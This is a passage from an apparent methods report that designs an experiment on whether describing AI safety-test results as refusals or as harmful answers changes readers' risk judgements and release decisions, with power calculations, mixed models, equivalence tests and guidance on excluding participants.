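| Refusals | The model refused 980 of the 1,000 harmful requests. | The model refused nearly all of the 1,000 harmful requests. |
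| Failures | The model gave harmful answers to 20 of the 1,000 harmful requests. | The model gave harmful answers to a few of the 1,000 harmful requests. |
| Both | The model refused 980 of the 1,000 harmful requests and gave harmful answers to 20. | The model refused nearly all of the 1,000 harmful requests and gave harmful answers to a few. |

Half the readers in the "both" groups should see the failures first, in case the order matters. The rest of the report should be identical in all six versions, including the description of the test, the safeguards and the caveats. It should also state that every response was either a refusal or a harmful answer, because otherwise readers can't work out one figure from the other.

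Someone who hasn't seen the table should then try to rebuild it from each numerical version. If rebuilding it from the refusal and failure versions produces different counts, the versions aren't equivalent. This check would rule out results like GPT-6-Luna's, in which many responses were neither refusals nor harmful answers.

The versions with quantifiers can't pass that check, because nobody can recover 20 from "a few". At best, an experimenter can match the phrases by asking a separate group of readers how many requests out of 1,000 each one brings to mind, then picking a pair whose typical answers add up to 1,000. "All but a small share" and "a small share" would match exactly, but the refusal version would then mention the failures too. Even with matched phrases, numbers and quantifiers give readers different information, so only comparisons within a column of the table test the frame.

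The word "refused" may also be less positive than it seems. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), people with a strong need for definite answers preferred an AI system that never refused over systems that sometimes did. Customers could associate refusals with an annoying product, even though every request in this test was harmful. An extra version could use Anthropic's wording and report the number of "harmless responses".

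### What to ask readers

After each report, readers would answer four questions in this order:

1. Would you release this model to the public now?
2. Would you spend $50,000 of your safety budget on another round of tests?
3. With the safeguards in place, how much risk of serious harm remains, from 0 to 10?
4. Going by this test alone, how many harmful answers would you expect in a million comparable requests?

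The question about the number comes last because asking it earlier would make people who had read only about refusals think about failures. The further tests have a price because almost everyone would ask for more testing if it were free.

Only the fourth question has a known answer. People's errors on it will probably be multiples rather than fixed amounts, so the experimenter can score it as

log₁₀(reader's estimate ÷ best estimate)

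For model A, an answer of 20,000 scores 0, 2,000 scores −1 and 200,000 scores +1. Scores between about −0.19 and 0.19 fall within the range the test supports. The logarithm of zero is undefined, so the experimenter needs a rule for readers who expect no harmful answers, such as scoring an answer of 0 as if it were 100.

Some readers of the refusal version will probably enter 980,000, the expected number of refusals, and score 1.69. If one reader in twenty did this, the group's average would rise by about 0.08, and the refusal wording would seem to make readers expect more harm. Similar confusion may explain the high estimates by Vicente and Matute's "80% correct" group. The experimenter should therefore count these reversed answers separately and compare the groups' medians as well as their averages.

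Experts misread such questions too. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, asked seven specialists how likely a criminal group would be to create malware with a language model's help. The researchers described the hardest hacking task the model could solve and gave a starting figure of 25% for a group without a model. The specialists' estimates rose to between 30% and 35% for the models of the time, and to between 40% and 65% for a model that could solve the hardest tasks. Two of the seven had misinterpreted the question, so the researchers had to discard their answers. A practice question with feedback, about something other than AI, would reveal many of these misreadings before the experiment starts.

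The risk rating has no correct answer, so the experimenter would compare each group's ratings with those of a fully informed reference group.

### How many readers

The number of readers depends on the size of the effect. For two groups of equal size, a 5% two-sided significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power), the number needed in each group is approximately

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²/d² ≈ 15.7/d²

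The best available guide to the effect size, d, is a study by Hunsicker and colleagues, in which switching between accuracy and error rates changed trust by 0.18 points on a scale with a standard deviation of 0.77. That makes d about 0.23, so the experiment needs roughly 290 readers per group, or about 1,740 for six versions.

Other comparisons need more:

| Comparison | Readers per group |
|---|---|
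| Refusals against failures, risk rating, d = 0.23 | 290 |
| The same, if the true effect is only d = 0.15 | 700 |
| Refusals against failures, release decision (50% against 59%) | 450 |
| Whether the frame effect differs by 0.23 between numbers and quantifiers | 575 |
| "Both" against one frame, if "both" falls halfway | 1,150 |

The effect could well be as small as 0.15 standard deviations, because published estimates of framing effects are probably too large on average. Whether printing both figures works would be especially hard to test, as the last row shows. If the judgements of readers who see both figures fall midway between those of the other two groups, they differ from each by only about 0.12 standard deviations.

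Rao and colleagues calculated that they needed only 15 people per profession, because they assumed an effect of f = 0.40. They call this effect medium, but it is large by the usual conventions. In a comparison of two groups, it corresponds to d = 0.8, more than three times the trust effect.

Policymakers are much harder to recruit than the public. Thaler and colleagues' experiment included 66. An experiment with that many, split into two groups of 33, could reliably detect only an effect of about d = 0.7 or larger. If the true effect were 0.23, the experiment would have about a 16% chance of detecting it. Any significant result would have to be at least 0.48, about twice the true effect, so it would overstate the effect's size.

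### Several reports per reader

Each reader can rate several reports on different models, and averaging a reader's ratings reduces noise. If the reader also sees both frames, how cautious they are in general no longer affects the comparison.

Let k be the number of reports per reader and r the correlation between one person's ratings of different reports. If each reader sees only one frame, the number needed per group is

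(15.7/d²) × (1 + (k − 1)r)/k

If each reader sees half of the reports in each frame, the total number needed is

(31.4/d²) × (1 − r)/k

The table assumes that r is 0.5, which a pilot study would have to check.

| Design | Total readers needed for d = 0.23 | Smallest effect that 66 readers can detect |
|---|---|---|
| One report each | 580 | 0.7 |
| Four reports each, all in one frame | 360 | 0.55 |
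| Four reports each, two in each frame | 72 | 0.25 |

Showing both frames to every reader would make an experiment with 66 policymakers feasible. But readers who see refusals in one report and failures in the next may notice the switch, convert every figure into the same form and stop responding to the frame. If this halved the effect, the experiment would need 288 readers instead of 72, still far fewer than the 580 needed if each reader saw only one report. The effect would have to shrink to about a third of its size before showing both frames required more readers.

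The more serious problem is that the result would understate the effect on a legislator who sees only one frame. The experimenter can guard against this by separately analysing responses to the first report each reader sees, because nobody has seen a second frame by then. With 66 policymakers, that analysis would be imprecise, but a large effect on the first report that disappeared by the fourth would still be evidence of this problem. Members of the public are easier to recruit, so it is safer to show each of them only one frame.

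It also helps to ask readers at the end what they thought the study was about. They could also rate the safety reports on a scale from neutral to biased, as people did after reading favourable or unfavourable news stories about robots in *Media Framing Moderates Risk-Benefit Perceptions and Value Tradeoffs in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026). The ratings would show whether one frame seemed more slanted than the other.

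### Writing the analysis down first

With four questions, three pairs of frames and two formats, the experimenter could make 24 comparisons. If the wording had no effect and the comparisons were independent, there would be a 71% chance of at least one result significant at the 5% level. The comparisons overlap, so the real chance would be lower, but still far above 5%.

Preregistration means publishing the plan before collecting data. The plan should name one main comparison, for example the risk rating after readers see "980 refused" against the rating after they see "20 harmful answers". It should also state the number of readers, how to handle readers' answers of zero, and the reasons for excluding a reader. The report can include other comparisons, labelled as exploratory.

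A preregistered plan also lets readers see what the researchers changed. Hunsicker and colleagues predicted in theirs that people who must justify their choice would prefer transparent AI systems. They later decided that their scenario didn't suit that prediction and made it an open question. They also left several related predictions out of the article, none of which had produced a significant result. They explain these changes in a footnote, and anyone can compare the article with the original plan.

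When each reader rates several reports, the ratings aren't independent, because some people give high ratings to everything and some reports describe riskier models. A mixed model allows for both kinds of similarity:

rating = b₀ + b₁·frame + b₂·format + b₃·frame·format + reader + report + error

Frame is coded −½ for refusals and +½ for failures, and format is coded −½ for numbers and +½ for quantifiers. The coefficient b₁ is the average effect of the frame, and b₃ is how much that effect differs between quantifiers and numbers. The "both" versions need coefficients of their own. Reader and report are random effects, which means the model treats these readers and reports as samples from larger populations. The model should also let the frame effect vary between readers and between reports.

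That variation makes an average effect estimated from only a few reports imprecise. Suppose the frame effect has a standard deviation of 0.2 across reports. With four reports, the standard error of the average effect is at least 0.2/√4 = 0.1, however many readers take part, so the experiment can't reliably detect an average effect below about 0.28. With sixteen reports, that threshold falls to about 0.14. The sample sizes above ignore this variation, so the experiment should use at least sixteen models instead of the four in the table, with each reader seeing a random four.

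### Showing that the frame doesn't matter

A nonsignificant difference doesn't prove that the frames work equally well. To support that claim, the experimenter can use an equivalence test, which requires choosing in advance the largest difference that would be too small to matter. The frames count as equivalent if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies within that margin on both sides of zero. (The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the procedure consists of two one-sided tests at 5% each.)

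For example, suppose a study with 290 readers per group finds a difference of d = 0.05. The 90% confidence interval would run from about −0.09 to 0.19, which would establish equivalence with a margin of 0.23 but not 0.1.

The equivalence margin should depend on what is at stake. If half of a group of readers would approve a model, a shift of 0.1 standard deviations would raise that share to about 54%, and a shift of 0.23 would raise it to about 59%. A regulator might ignore the smaller change but care about the larger one. If the true difference is zero, an 80% chance of establishing equivalence requires about 17.1/m² readers per group, where m is the margin in standard deviations. That is about 310 readers per group for a margin of 0.23 and about 1,700 for 0.1.

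A null result is also uninformative if readers weren't paying attention or the rating scale was too crude. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) varied whether briefings described AI in human terms. As a safeguard, it also gave another group articles about severe risks to society, to check that one reading session could change people's views at all. The safety-report experiment has a similar check built in, because model C gives harmful answers twelve times as often as model B. If readers rate the two as equally risky, the experiment can't show whether framing matters.

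The same comparison can show whether refusal figures obscure differences between models, as fat-free percentages obscured differences between foods in Sanford and colleagues' experiments. If they do, the ratings of models B and C will differ less after "470 of 500 refused" than after "30 of 500 answered".

### Why nobody should be dropped for failing a check

Experimenters often ask people at the end which version they saw and exclude those who get it wrong, as Hunsicker and colleagues did. *How to Disclose?* (2026), a set of crowdfunding experiments, excluded 52 people who failed a check on what they had read, but also analysed the full sample.

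Excluding readers after random assignment can create an apparent framing effect where none exists, because assignment makes the groups comparable only if everyone stays in. Suppose half of all readers worry about AI and rate a model's risk at 7, while the other half are relaxed and rate it at 4, whichever frame they see. Both framing groups then average 5.5.

Now the experimenter asks whether the report described refusals or harmful answers. Worried people tend to remember harmful answers, and relaxed people tend to remember refusals. In the failure group, 90% of worried readers and 60% of relaxed readers pass, so the average rating among those who pass is

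(0.9 × 7 + 0.6 × 4)/(0.9 + 0.6) = 5.8

In the refusal group, the pass rates are reversed and the average is 5.2. The exclusions alone have produced a difference of 0.6 points. If the ratings have a standard deviation of 2, that is d = 0.3, which is larger than the effect the experiment was designed to detect.

Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018) warn in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment* that excluding people based on anything the treatment could have changed can bias the results. Excluding people by reading time also carries this risk, because a version that needs more arithmetic takes longer to read. Aronow, Baron and Pinson (2019) show in *A Note on Dropping Experimental Subjects who Fail a Manipulation Check* that the bias can be serious, and recommend focusing on results from the full sample. The main analysis should therefore include everyone who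 was randomised and answered. Hunsicker and colleagues put their data online, so someone could check whether the trust effect remains when the excluded people are included.

Including inattentive people dilutes the effect, because someone who skipped the report can't respond to its wording. A release committee presumably reads more carefully than an online panel, so the effect among attentive readers is worth knowing too. *A General Statistical Framework for Attention and Manipulation Checks* (Nakamura and Imai, 2026) provides a way to estimate it. The paper reanalyses an experiment in which people read one of two news articles about a planned Ku Klux Klan rally, one stressing free speech and the other public safety, then said whether the university should allow the rally.

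That experiment had four attention checks. Between 69% and 81% of people passed each one, and the correlations between checks were all below 0.5, so passing any single check was only a rough sign of attention. Nakamura and Imai show that three checks are enough to estimate the effect among people who were really attentive, if the errors on different checks are unrelated. Their estimate was larger than both the effect in the full sample and the effect among people who passed the checks. An experiment on safety reports could include three such checks and report this estimate second.

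It is safe to exclude someone for failing an attention check if the check comes before the first report and has nothing to do with refusals or failures, because the frame can't have influenced the result. The same goes for a question about how worried people are about AI. But asking that question first may make readers more worried, while asking it after the reports could let the frame influence their answers. *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs* (Blackwell, Brown and colleagues, 2025) analyses this trade-off. Asking the question a week earlier, in a separate survey, would largely avoid both problems.

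People who quit partway can cause the same bias as people whom the experimenter removes. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026), 92% of participants finished in three of the groups, but 85% finished in the two groups that read about manipulation strategies. The researchers calculated Lee bounds, which show how far the missing people could have changed the result. The method trims the group with more finishers until the completion rates match, removing its highest scorers in one calculation and its lowest in the other. One observed difference of 0.23 could have been anywhere from 0.05 to 0.43, so it remained positive even in the worst case. If readers of one safety report quit more often than readers of another, the experimenter should calculate these bounds too.

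### What each result would mean

| Result | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| After reading failures, people expect more harmful answers and rate the risk higher | The frame changes beliefs about frequency, so at least one group has misjudged the evidence |
| People expect the same number but rate the risk higher after failures | Readers understand the rate and react to the words, or to what they infer about the developer |
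| Ratings differ but release decisions don't | Decisions may be more stable, but only a narrow interval would show it |
| The frame matters with quantifiers but not with numbers | A rule requiring counts would remove most of the effect |
| Readers of both figures answer like readers of refusals | Printing both figures doesn't cancel out the frames |
| People rate the risk higher after refusals | "Refused" isn't the favourable frame, or readers have confused the two figures |
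| All differences fall within the equivalence margin | For these readers, the choice of frame matters too little to regulate |

If readers expect the same number of harmful answers but still rate the risk differently, the experimenter could repeat the study and tell readers that the report had to use wording from an industry template. If the difference disappeared, that would point to information leakage, in which readers infer something from the writer's choice of words, and if it remained, that would point to the associations of the words themselves.

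Requests for further tests can help explain the release decisions. If readers of the failure version approve the model less often and also pay for more tests, they probably feel uncertain. If they approve it less often but don't pay for more tests, they have probably decided that the risk is too high.

All of these reports describe a single model, but system cards often compare a new model with the last one. A follow-up should add a predecessor that refused 960 of 1,000 requests and gave harmful answers to 40. If the pattern from the drug trial holds, the new model will look better when the report gives failures rather than refusals. In that case, a rule requiring developers to report failures would make readers stricter about a company's first model and more lenient about each improved successor.
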